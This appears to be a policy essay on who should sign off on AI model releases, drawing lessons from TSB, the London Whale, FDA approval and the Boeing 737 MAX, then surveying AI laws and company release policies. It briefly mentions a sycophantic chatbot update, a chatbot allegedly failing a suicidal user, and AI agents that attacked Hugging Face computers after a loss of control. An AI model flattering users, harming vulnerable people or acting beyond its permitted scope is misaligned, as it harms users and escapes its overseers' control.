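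The most useful case for AI is the bank TSB's failed launch of a new computer system. In April 2018, TSB moved millions of customers to the system over a weekend, and many could not reach their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks, also fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. It found he had not done enough to make sure the supplier running the system was ready. A hospital executive who accepts an AI developer's assurances without checking them would be in a similar position.

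Cases like Abarca's are rare. The regulators have published only a handful of penalties against senior managers in ten years, and several concern personal misconduct rather than weak supervision. In 2018, for example, they fined Barclays' chief executive, Jes Staley, about £642,000 for trying to identify a whistleblower.

Few penalties could mean that managers have become more careful or that regulators seldom pursue them. When the PRA evaluated the regime in 2020, about 95% of the firms it surveyed said the rules had improved behaviour. But firms have a reason to praise a regime to the regulator that runs it, and the survey could not show how they would have behaved without the rules. Written responsibilities probably help most before anything goes wrong, because a manager who has accepted a duty in writing has reason to ask for the staff and information to perform it.

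Firms broadly favour the regime but criticise its approvals, certification and paperwork, according to Reed Smith's *FCA and PRA confirm changes to SMCR* (2026). The government and regulators began reviewing it in December 2022, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA and PRA finalise rules on SMCR phase 1 reforms* (2026). HFW's *Key update on SM&CR reforms* (2026) reports that they now want to halve the regime's burden while keeping individual accountability.

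Most of the first changes took effect in April 2026. They simplify criminal record checks, temporary cover for absent managers, and statements of responsibilities, among other things, according to *PS26/6* (2026), a policy statement from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). Larger changes need an Act of Parliament. These include replacing the annual certification of staff with something lighter and cutting the deadline for approving managers from three months to two. The FCA (2026) reported that the Prudential Regulation Authority already decided 98% of applications within two months, so paperwork may be a bigger problem for firms than delays.

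### Colleagues who test a bank's models

Banks use statistical models to decide who gets a loan and how much money they might lose in a bad week. After the financial crisis, US regulators asked them to have each model tested by people who had not built it. The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), often called SR 11-7, describes this as "effective challenge". (The OCC, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, supervises national banks.)

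Under the 2011 guidance, validators had to have the skill to understand the model, no stake in whether it passed, and enough influence to get it changed. They checked its design and data, tried extreme inputs, and compared its predictions with what happened. If they found serious faults, the bank was supposed to stop using the model or tightly restrict its use until someone fixed the faults, and to reject the model if no one could. Control staff could allow temporary exceptions, with limits on the model's use and a deadline for finishing the tests. Material changes needed validation too, and every model needed a review at least once a year. The bank's list of models named the people responsible for developing and validating each one.

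JPMorgan Chase soon showed how this could go wrong. For four days in a row in January 2012, its Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits, exceeded its limit on value at risk, an estimate of how much it might lose in a given period. This also pushed the whole bank over its limit. On January 30 the office switched to a new model that appeared to halve its risk, according to *JPMorgan Chase London Whale Z* (Zeissler, Bennett and Metrick, 2014).

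A week earlier, a trader had told the model's builder to "keep the pressure on our friends in Model Validation". The bank's own investigation found some evidence that the reviewers had hurried as a result, according to Business Insider's *How The London Whale Debacle Is Partly The Result Of An Error*. Staff had to run the new model by copying figures between spreadsheets, and its formulas contained errors. The bank eventually went back to the old model.

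By then, the traders had roughly tripled the size of their position. They lost $6.2 billion by the end of the year, and regulators fined the bank about $1 billion. The bad model doesn't explain the whole loss, since the traders and their managers also ignored other risk limits. But the bank had separate validators, and they still seem to have yielded to the people who wanted the model. OpenAI's safety testers were in a similar position before the launch of GPT-4o.

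Regulators replaced the 2011 guidance in April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* still calls for validators with expertise, independence and the standing to get changes made, and validation still generally comes before a model's first use. But the new text mentions "an urgent business need" as a reason to use a model before validation is finished. The bank should then tell the people affected about the model's limitations and consider restricting its use. The exception is reasonable for a bank facing a sudden crisis, but a company racing to market will see nearly every launch as urgent.

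Examiners will no longer criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, although they can still act against unsafe practices. The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it excludes generative AI and agentic AI, which takes actions. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) says these were excluded because they are new and changing quickly, and promises to ask for comments on how banks use them. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) objected that this left bankers to work out the hardest questions themselves.

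In November the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for AI systems, which it calls "super intelligence" after a presidential order. The framework suggests basing controls on what could happen if a system fails, not on how advanced it is. A simple program that can move money may need more supervision than a sophisticated one that drafts memos. It also suggests that banks name an accountable executive, require approval at important stages, and reassess a system after a material change. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that none of these suggestions is an enforceable requirement.

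### Agencies that approve products before sale

A drug company in the United States needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it can sell a new medicine. The company tests the drug in the laboratory and then on people, usually in three phases. The FDA examines the results and decides whether the drug is safe and effective enough to sell for a particular condition. Its staff often reanalyse the company's data and can inspect the trial sites.

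The modern system owes a lot to Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer who repeatedly refused to approve the sedative thalidomide in 1960 and 1961, despite pressure from its manufacturer, because she thought the evidence of its safety was inadequate. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, most of them in countries that had allowed its sale. Unlike JPMorgan's validators, Kelsey worked for an agency that earned nothing from the product. In 1962 Congress strengthened the FDA's powers and required manufacturers to prove that their drugs worked.

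Medical devices get less scrutiny. The riskiest generally need full approval, but makers can sell many others by showing that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. This saves time when the new device really is similar, but it works poorly for a new kind of AI product because there may be nothing comparable.

Regulators miss many dangers even when they give a medicine full approval. Nicholas Downing and colleagues studied 222 new medicines that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010, and found that about a third later had a safety problem serious enough for a withdrawal, a prominent new warning or a public alert. Most of these medicines stayed on sale, so the figure is not a failure rate, but it shows that regulators have to keep monitoring medicines after approving them.

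Rushing makes such problems more likely, even at an agency that sells nothing. Since 1992, the FDA has collected fees from drug companies and worked to deadlines for its decisions. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to be withdrawn later for safety reasons. FDA staff disputed the data, but Downing's team also found more safety problems among drugs approved close to a deadline. Reviewers may leave their hardest cases until last, which would explain part of the pattern.

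### How Boeing checked its own aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify every new airliner design before the aircraft can carry passengers. It does not have enough engineers to check everything, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to check parts of the design on its behalf. These employees know the aircraft well, but the manufacturer still pays them and controls their careers.

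Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011 because its rival Airbus was winning orders for a more efficient version of the A320. The new 737 had larger engines, which changed how it handled. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically, and let it act on a single sensor's reading. In the crashes of 2018 and 2019, a false reading made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

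By late 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 737 MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing, according to the US transportation department's inspector general. Boeing had also made the plane's MCAS flight-control software much more powerful during development, and important FAA engineers did not know. The House transportation committee (2020) found that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly, and had called the result catastrophic. Boeing had assumed in its safety analysis that pilots would respond in about four seconds. Some of the employees authorised to represent the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no sign that they had told the agency.

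The committee blamed the schedule and the competition with Airbus for some of these failures. Boeing also wanted to spare airlines the cost of training pilots in simulators, and had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each plane if such training proved necessary. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the authorised employees who replied reported potential "undue pressure", and 29% worried about what would happen if they complained.

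Delegation was only part of the problem, because an independent regulator can also be too slow to withdraw an approval it has already given. After the first 737 MAX crash, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency still let the planes fly while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash followed less than five months after the first.

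Despite the MAX crashes, aircraft certification probably deserves some of the credit for the safety of US passenger airlines, along with pilot training, air traffic control and the practice of investigating every serious accident. Accidents on those airlines killed only a couple of people between early 2009 and January 2025. In 2020 Congress continued to let manufacturers' employees act for the FAA, but required the agency to approve each of them and introduced penalties for managers who interfere with them.

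### Blame without power

A company that names a head of safety may simply be choosing whom to blame. The only person prosecuted over the 737 MAX was Mark Forkner, a technical pilot who had asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. His lawyers called him a scapegoat, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. In the Tempe case, prosecutors likewise charged the safety driver but nobody who had decided to put her in the car alone.

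Abarca's case is less clear. He ran TSB's technology and could have demanded better evidence from the supplier, so the fine was for something within his control. But he did not run the whole bank, and the regulators fined no other individual over the launch. A junior executive risks losing the job by objecting to a chief executive's launch date, but risks a fine for agreeing to it only if the launch goes wrong and a regulator investigates.

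The remedy is to hold people responsible for what they have the power to prevent. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a company warehouse. He had delegated the cleaning, but he had the authority to make sure it happened. The Court also accepted that an executive who was powerless to prevent a violation could raise that as a defence. For an AI company, this would mean giving the head of safety real authority to stop a launch. A chief executive who keeps the right to overrule the head of safety should have to sign any decision to do so and send the head of safety's objection to the board.

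Many chief executives ask divisional managers to certify their own figures before the company files its accounts, and those managers may ask their staff to do the same. This can reveal problems, since a manager who refuses to sign has to explain why. It can also let the chief executive say that everybody else had approved. The British regime deals with this fairly well, because a senior manager can delegate a task but still has to choose a suitable person and supervise the work.

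Approval also takes time and money, which large companies can spare more easily. The FDA charges more than $4 million to review a typical application for a new drug, though small companies can often avoid the fee on their first one. Zito (2020), in *SOX302 Certifications*, writes that managers universally hate the certificates and control reports, especially at small companies. Regulators often respond by exempting small firms, as US bank regulators largely did in 2026. For AI, a company's size doesn't reliably indicate how dangerous its products are, since a small team can release a model that millions of people download. The OCC's idea of matching controls to the possible consequences would work better.

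But unlike a company's own sign-off, a rule that applies to every competitor removes the reward for rushing in the two-firm example. Firms may still race to finish their applications, as Boeing and Airbus raced to finish their aircraft, so the agency must be able to refuse a rushed application.

### What would work for AI products

The drug approval process is hard to apply to a general-purpose chatbot. A drug trial tests a fixed substance against a particular disease, whereas a chatbot may write code for one person and discuss suicide with another. The FDA's method better suits narrow products, such as software for finding tumours in scans.

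Bank guidance offers a more practical way to handle a product with many uses. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC said they expected vendors to show their test results and explain their models' limits, and banks to validate their own use of those models. Similarly, an AI developer could sign for its model's general dangers and for every use it advertises, and a hospital or insurer could sign for the job it gives the model. The developer would still have to consider uses it does not advertise, because people don't always keep to a product's official purpose. Doctors, for example, often prescribe drugs for conditions the FDA has not approved them to treat, which is legal.

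Each signature should also apply to a particular version. Boeing strengthened MCAS after its original safety assessment, and OpenAI's sycophantic update changed a chatbot that people were already using. A developer could decide in advance which changes need a new sign-off, such as a new training signal, access to a user's bank account, or a version for children. The FDA lets makers of AI-enabled devices submit a plan for making and testing future changes. The maker can update the device within the plan without applying again, but needs a new review for changes outside it. This is probably the best existing model for AI products that change every few weeks. But it works only if somebody can tell which changes matter, and that is hard because a small adjustment to a chatbot's training can alter its behaviour in ways that nobody predicted.

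Independent validation would carry over to AI if the validators could delay a release and their bonuses did not depend on the launch date. If a company has to release a product before the validators finish, it could copy the 2011 rule on exceptions by limiting the number of users and setting a deadline for completing the tests. This would have suited GPT-4o, which launched while its outside testers were still working.

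The Sarbanes-Oxley certificate would be most useful for making sure that bad news reaches the people who decide. Before a major release, a chief executive could certify having read the test results and told the board about every unfinished test and unresolved objection. Checking whether a written objection reached the board would be much easier than proving that a chief executive knew a model was dangerous, which would be as difficult as proving what Scrushy knew.

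## What must an AI company do by law before release?

None of the main AI laws requires a company's board to approve a launch. China requires companies to clear public chatbots with a regulator before release. The European Union (EU) has written the most detailed rules, but those for high-risk products do not apply until December 2027 or later. American states mostly require the largest developers to publish their safety plans, and the federal government relies on companies' promises. The table shows the position in December 2026.

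| Law or arrangement | Products covered | Needed before release | Named approver | Who checks | Largest fine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | AI for hiring, credit, policing and similar uses, and AI in regulated products | Risk management, quality management, conformity assessment | Someone signs a declaration, at any rank | Usually the company, sometimes an outside body | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
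| EU AI Act, largest general-purpose models (in force) | Models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | Safety tests and, under a voluntary code, a model report | None, though the code allocates responsibility | The EU's AI Office | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| California SB 53 (in force) | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | A transparency report, plus a published framework from large developers | None | The attorney general | $1 million per violation |
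| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Similar to California | Similar to California | None | A new state office and the attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Colorado's AI law (from January 2027) | Tools that help decide on jobs, loans, housing and similar matters | Documents for deployers, notices for the people affected | None | The attorney general | $20,000 per violation |
| China's generative AI rules (in force) | Public services that can shape opinion | Security assessment and filing | Three signatures in draft guidance | The internet regulator | Varies, and the regulator can suspend the service |
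| South Korea's AI Basic Act (in force) | "High-impact" AI and the largest models | Risk management and notices to users | None | The science ministry | 30 million won, about $20,000 |
| US federal arrangements (voluntary) | The most capable models | Early access for government testers | None | Government testers and hired auditors | None |

### High-risk products in Europe

The EU's AI Act treats a system as high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as lifts or medical devices, or if its maker intends it for a listed sensitive use, such as hiring, marking exams, credit scoring or border control. The duties for the listed uses were due to start in August 2026. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, moved them to December 2, 2027, and those for regulated products to August 2, 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

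Once the relevant rules of the EU AI Act apply, a company that wants to sell a program for ranking job applicants will have to identify the harms the program could cause, including through foreseeable misuse, then reduce them and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It must test the program before release against measures it has chosen in advance. It also needs written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its products (a quality-management system) and a technical file that regulators can inspect. It must then formally check that the program meets the Act's requirements (a conformity assessment). If the program passes, the company signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and enters the program in an EU database.

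For most of the listed uses, including hiring, the company does this assessment itself. An outside body must take part for some biometric systems and for products whose own safety laws already require one, such as many medical devices. A company could therefore be careless in both ranking job applicants and assessing itself, and a regulator might learn of it only when rejected applicants complain.

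The declaration is the closest equivalent in these laws to the certificate that American chief executives sign for their companies' accounts. It must give the signatory's name and function, and by issuing it the company takes responsibility for the product's compliance. But any authorised employee can sign, and the Act sets no personal penalty for signing a false declaration. The signatory vouches that the product meets the Act's requirements, but does not have to judge whether the company should launch it. The quality-management system must set out the responsibilities of managers and staff, but a company could comply by naming a compliance chief who has no power to stop a release.

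A substantial change to the product triggers a new assessment unless the company planned and documented the change in the original one. The FDA similarly accepts update plans for AI-enabled devices. Systems already on the market when the rules start are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. This exemption is reasonable for old products, but it also gives companies a reason to launch before December 2027.

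All deployers of high-risk systems must assign human oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. Public bodies, and companies using AI to score credit or price life and health insurance, will also have to assess a high-risk system's effect on people's rights before first using it.

A general-purpose chatbot is not usually high-risk under these rules, even if some users confide in it about suicide, but the Act's prohibitions could still apply. Since February 2025, the Act has banned companies from marketing AI that uses manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause significant harm. ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* explains that the Omnibus added restrictions on AI that makes child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate deepfakes. These restrictions took effect on December 2, 2026. Breaking a prohibition can cost a company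 up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover.

### Europe's code for the largest models

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it. The developer of such a model must test it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce the risks. These duties began in August 2025. A year later, the European Commission gained the power to fine developers who break them.

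A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives the details. Developers that sign its safety chapter promise to set out in a framework how much risk they will accept. For each new model, they prepare a report describing the tests, the safeguards and why they consider the remaining risk acceptable. They should normally send the report to the European Commission's AI Office by the time the model goes on sale, but a developer acting in good faith can send an interim version first and the full report up to 15 working days later. The AI Office does not have to approve the report, but it can investigate afterwards, and the Commission can restrict a model or order its withdrawal.

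The code divides responsibility for systemic risk among four groups. Someone, such as a board committee, must oversee the risk. Executives must manage it in the parts of the business they run. Others monitor it, perhaps under a chief risk officer, and internal auditors or similar staff check that the arrangements work. Developers must also give these people enough money, staff and information to do the job. This is closer to the British regime for senior bankers than the American laws are, but the code doesn't specify which of these people must approve a launch, or what happens if they disagree.

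The code also gives signatories less legal protection than an official standard would. A company that follows a standard published in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to have met the corresponding duty. The European Parliament notes that following the code creates no such presumption and that, by October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models.

### California and the states that followed

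California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Those developers must publish and follow a framework explaining how they test for catastrophic risk and how they review the results when deciding whether to deploy a model. Every covered developer must publish a transparency report by the time it launches a new or substantially modified model, and a large developer's report must summarise its assessment of catastrophic risk.

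SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. This covers help with biological weapons, for example, but not a chatbot that harms users one at a time. A developer could therefore publish an excellent framework under the law without testing for sycophancy.

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and published its system card almost three months later. If SB 53 had applied and the model had been large enough, OpenAI would have had to publish a report on launch day. But the law sets no minimum testing period, so a week of tests would have been lawful as long as the company's own framework allowed it.

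OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro without a system card in March 2026, when SB 53 was already in force. Whether the law required a separate report depends partly on whether the Pro version counts as a new or substantially modified model. This gives companies an obvious reason to describe their best product as a variant of a cheaper one when they can.

SB 53 requires large developers to give staff an anonymous way to report dangers and to share those reports with directors and officers at least once a quarter. Directors who had received such a report would find it harder to claim that nobody had warned them. The law does not specify who must approve a release.

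In 2025, New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, whose original version would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. The amended Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. Illinois has also passed a law on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

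California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, deals more directly with the kind of harm that Adam Raine's parents allege. Since January 2026, the law has required companies offering such chatbots to have a protocol for preventing suicidal content and referring users to crisis services, and it allows injured users to sue. It is less clear how far the law covers a general assistant like ChatGPT.

### Colorado's smaller law

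In 2024, Colorado passed the first broad American law on AI decisions. It would have required developers and deployers to use reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Many deployers would also have had to run a risk-management programme and assess a system's likely effects. Legislators delayed the law once, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower one that takes effect in January 2027.

Under the new version, developers must tell deployers what a tool is for and what its limits are. Companies that use the tool for an important decision must notify the person affected and, if the decision goes against them, explain the tool's part in it. The person can correct wrong data and ask for a human to reconsider. These rights help someone whom a program has rejected for a loan, but they mostly apply after the program is in use. The original law came closer to making companies consider the danger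 before release.

### China's test before launch

China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require a company to complete a security assessment and file with the authorities before opening an influential service to the public. The company tests its model and sends the results to the local office of the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. Officials may test the model themselves before the national office decides whether to accept the filing. The procedure is formally a registration, but it works much like a licence because services subject to it cannot lawfully launch without it. By the end of 2024 the regulator had accepted 302 services.

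A 2024 version of the technical guidance called for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk. Testers had to try at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the answers had to be acceptable. An October 2023 draft also required at least three responsible people to sign the report when a company assessed itself. Joint signatures would make it hard for a chief executive to say that the safety team had acted alone.

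Many of the risks covered by China's pre-release test are political, including "subversion of state power". A chatbot can pass because it reliably avoids criticizing the government, so passing is weak evidence that it will help somebody in a mental health crisis. China's system shows that a state can hold back hundreds of AI products until they pass a test. The danger of requiring state approval is that officials can also use it to block products that are merely inconvenient.

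South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, is lighter. It requires companies to check whether a product counts as high-impact, which can include AI used in hospitals, hiring or lending. If it does, they need a risk-management plan, human supervision and records of the steps they took. Developers of models trained using more than 10²⁶ operations must assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life. The government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, and the maximum fine of about $20,000 is small for a large developer.

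### Voluntary tests in Washington

The US federal government arranges testing before release but does not require it. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order inviting developers to give national security agencies early access to their most capable models. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) explains that the agencies have up to 30 days to review a model but no power to approve or block its launch.

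Some observers doubt that the arrangement is really voluntary. Hess (2026) raised that doubt in July in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, and also questioned which models the arrangement covered. The administration finished the procedure in August but had still not published it in September, when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) wrote in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a proposed licensing law would in effect formalise what the administration already does. A developer that wants government contracts may well hesitate to launch a model if officials object. If so, an unpublished procedure is a poor substitute for a law, because outsiders cannot tell what the government tested or why a model passed.

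Six companies went further in September by signing a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with the White House. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised internal controls, independent audits and an independent board committee to review reports on those controls. The administration announced no means of enforcement, and Trump called the agreement "morally binding", according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump listed the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that would deal with bad actors.

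The companies have since agreed that by December 31 each will form a team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim to" convene the board committee. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

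The commitment could still matter if a launch goes wrong. A board committee that receives safety reports has less excuse for missing a serious problem, and a company that promises an audit but never completes one gives a state attorney general evidence for a deception claim. But the committee reviews compliance with the commitment and does not have to see a model before the company releases it. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) welcomes the agreement as a step towards self-regulation but accepts that it leaves questions unanswered.

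### The attempts to override state laws

The Trump administration and many developers would prefer a single national approach. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and told officials to look for federal funding they could withhold from states that kept those laws.

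An executive order cannot repeal a state law. The privacy group EPIC has opposed each federal move since that order, arguing that neither a president nor an agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Congress can override these laws, as can an agency using powers Congress has given it, and judges can strike down any that violate the Constitution. xAI sued to block Colorado's original law in April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case. Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* still treated Colorado as the test case in October.

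Congress has moved away from overriding state AI laws. In June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan circulated a House draft that would have suspended some of these laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their narrower FRONTIER Act, in July, would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, while leaving child-protection laws and general liability in place. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected to the override and to the bill's lack of a whistleblower channel.

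Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that House committees had approved 11 AI bills by mid-September, but none had reached a full House vote. Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act without Obernolte's formal support. According to Hashim and colleagues, neither her new version nor its two main rivals would override stronger state laws. The state laws therefore remain in place, and developers have to plan for all of them.

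### Approval or disclosure?

Requiring approval has a major advantage over the alternatives because it can stop a launch. China's filing requirement comes closest to this for chatbots, and the EU's outside assessments come closest for some narrower products. The drawbacks are delay, political interference and the risk that a regulator approves whatever a powerful company sends it.

Disclosure laws let a company set its own level of caution and then hold it to what it published. They cost little, they give each company some reason to believe its rivals are testing, and a broken promise is good evidence in a lawsuit. But a developer can protect itself by promising less. SB 53 lets a large developer rewrite its framework at any time, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A developer that expects to need an exception can also write one into its framework beforehand.

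The EU's rules for high-risk AI mostly let companies assess for themselves whether they meet the law's requirements. Self-assessment is much better suited to properties that others can check later, such as whether a hiring program rejects equally qualified women more often than men, than to whether a risk is "acceptable", because even honest engineers could disagree about that.

California and the EU differ more in their penalties than in the duties they impose. Suppose a developer with $20 billion of annual revenue could earn an extra $50 million by launching before it finishes its safety report. California's maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, so launching early would be profitable even if the state were certain to catch it. The EU's maximum is 3% of turnover, or $600 million, so waiting would be the better financial choice if the chance of a full fine exceeded about 8%. Regulators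 rarely impose the maximum, but California's is too low for the fine alone to deter a company of that size.

### Proposals for a required sign-off

California's SB 1047 would have required a developer's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, to sign a statement of compliance for the attorney general, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. He argued that a law focused on the largest models could give the public a false sense of security when smaller models might prove just as dangerous. In November 2026 the state published recommendations for mandatory baseline standards and emergency powers, none of which is yet law, according to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*.

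Three federal proposals would give the Commerce Department power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get a licence before releasing each advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use or release them. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards and would rely on private verifiers. Hashim and colleagues call the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three, but most of it would take effect only after 18 months, by which time developers will have released several generations of models.

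All of these would make an outsider's judgement matter more, but they wouldn't necessarily specify who inside a company must decide whether to release a model. The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) required a developer's framework to explain how the developer reviews its test results to make that decision, but not to name the person who makes it. Adding that requirement would take almost no extra work. The bill already provided for an annual outside audit of whether the company had followed its framework, so the auditor could have checked that the named person had signed off on each launch.

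Under the July bill, a verifier would lose its licence if models it had assessed turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had spotted the problem and recommended a fix that the developer ignored. The rule is clever because it would give verifiers a strong reason to put objections in writing, where a board or a court could later find them.

Outside groups want the government to set the standards. In a September letter to senators, ARI (2026) and other organisations asked for binding rules, compulsory independent audits and freedom for states to go further. OpenAI has also backed compulsory independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

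### Cost, age and expertise

The complaint about cost is strongest for small companies. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports a European Commission estimate that compliance will cost between €23,850 and €40,400 for each of some high-risk systems. That is about 5% to 8% of annual revenue for a firm with sales of €500,000, but a negligible share for a large company. The usual response is to put the heaviest duties on the biggest developers. SB 53 does this through its revenue threshold, and the EU has simplified some duties for smaller firms. Exemptions are harder to defend when a small company sells software that decides who gets medical care.

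*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus, which postponed those requirements, mainly bought time. European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk AI, on quality management. The delay was probably sensible, because companies cannot easily prepare to meet standards that have not been published, but it leaves several more years in which careless products can enter the market.

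Legislators can reduce the problem by writing a general duty into the statute and letting a regulator update the details. The July FRONTIER bill tried this, but mistakenly let officials raise the amount of computing power that brings a model under the law and not lower it. Developers keep finding ways to train capable models with less computing, so officials would have needed the authority to lower the threshold at least as much as the authority to raise it.

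The shortage of expertise is the most serious objection. Trump told reporters that it is "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models". The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) responded to a similar worry about her June draft by saying that private verifiers are more agile than a federal regulator. They may be, but somebody in government still has to recognise a bad verifier, as the aviation regulator's experience with Boeing suggests. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an online forum post, points out that the July bill gave a new official a long list of rules to write but created the official's position in a single line of its definitions. The federal testing centre, CAISI, also needed money from Congress, and Gizmodo reported that the June draft would have given it $300 million. Paying for experts is an answer to this objection, though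 the government will struggle to match salaries at the companies the experts would inspect.

### Enforcement so far

China has done the most to enforce its rules before anyone proves an injury. Local regulators in cities including Shanghai and Chongqing have acted against companies that offered chatbots without the required assessment or filing. As of early December 2026, no fine appears to have become public under SB 53, South Korea's Act or the EU's rules for general-purpose models.

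In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public accusation under SB 53. It alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that the company rated a high cybersecurity risk, without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI answered that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also act independently for long periods. Because SB 53 enforces a developer's own promises, a developer can benefit from vague wording that it wrote itself.

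When California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, he relied on the state's older business-practices and nuisance laws. SB 53 generally requires developers to report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the agents had attacked computers. The July FRONTIER bill would have required developers to report losing control of a model even if nobody was hurt.

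## Who can stop a launch inside an AI company today?

American and European law lets developers choose who approves their launches. Under most of the large companies' published policies, the chief executive or managers who work for the chief executive make the final decision. OpenAI and Anthropic also give some power to people outside management. The table summarises the companies' own policies, using the versions published in 2025 for Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI.

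| Company | Prepares the safety case | Recommends | Decides | Role for people outside management |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Safety and testing teams | Safety Advisory Group of senior staff | Chief executive or a delegate | A committee of the nonprofit's board can halt a release |
| Anthropic | In-house experts | Nobody formally, though colleagues comment | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and a trust must approve in some cases |
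| Google DeepMind | Safety researchers | Not specified | Councils of senior staff | None specified |
| Microsoft | Staff who assess the model | The same staff | Executives in charge of AI governance, or delegates | None specified |
| Meta | Research and product teams | Reviewers from several fields | A senior leadership team | None specified |
| xAI | A "risk owner" for each main danger | Not specified | Not specified | None specified |

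### How OpenAI decides

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, staff write one report on what a new model can do and another on its safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group reads both, judges how much risk remains and recommends whether to launch. The group cannot veto a launch, because the company's leaders can reject its advice or decide without waiting for it. Leaders also appoint the group's members. An appendix gives the final decision to the chief executive or a delegate, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the leaders.

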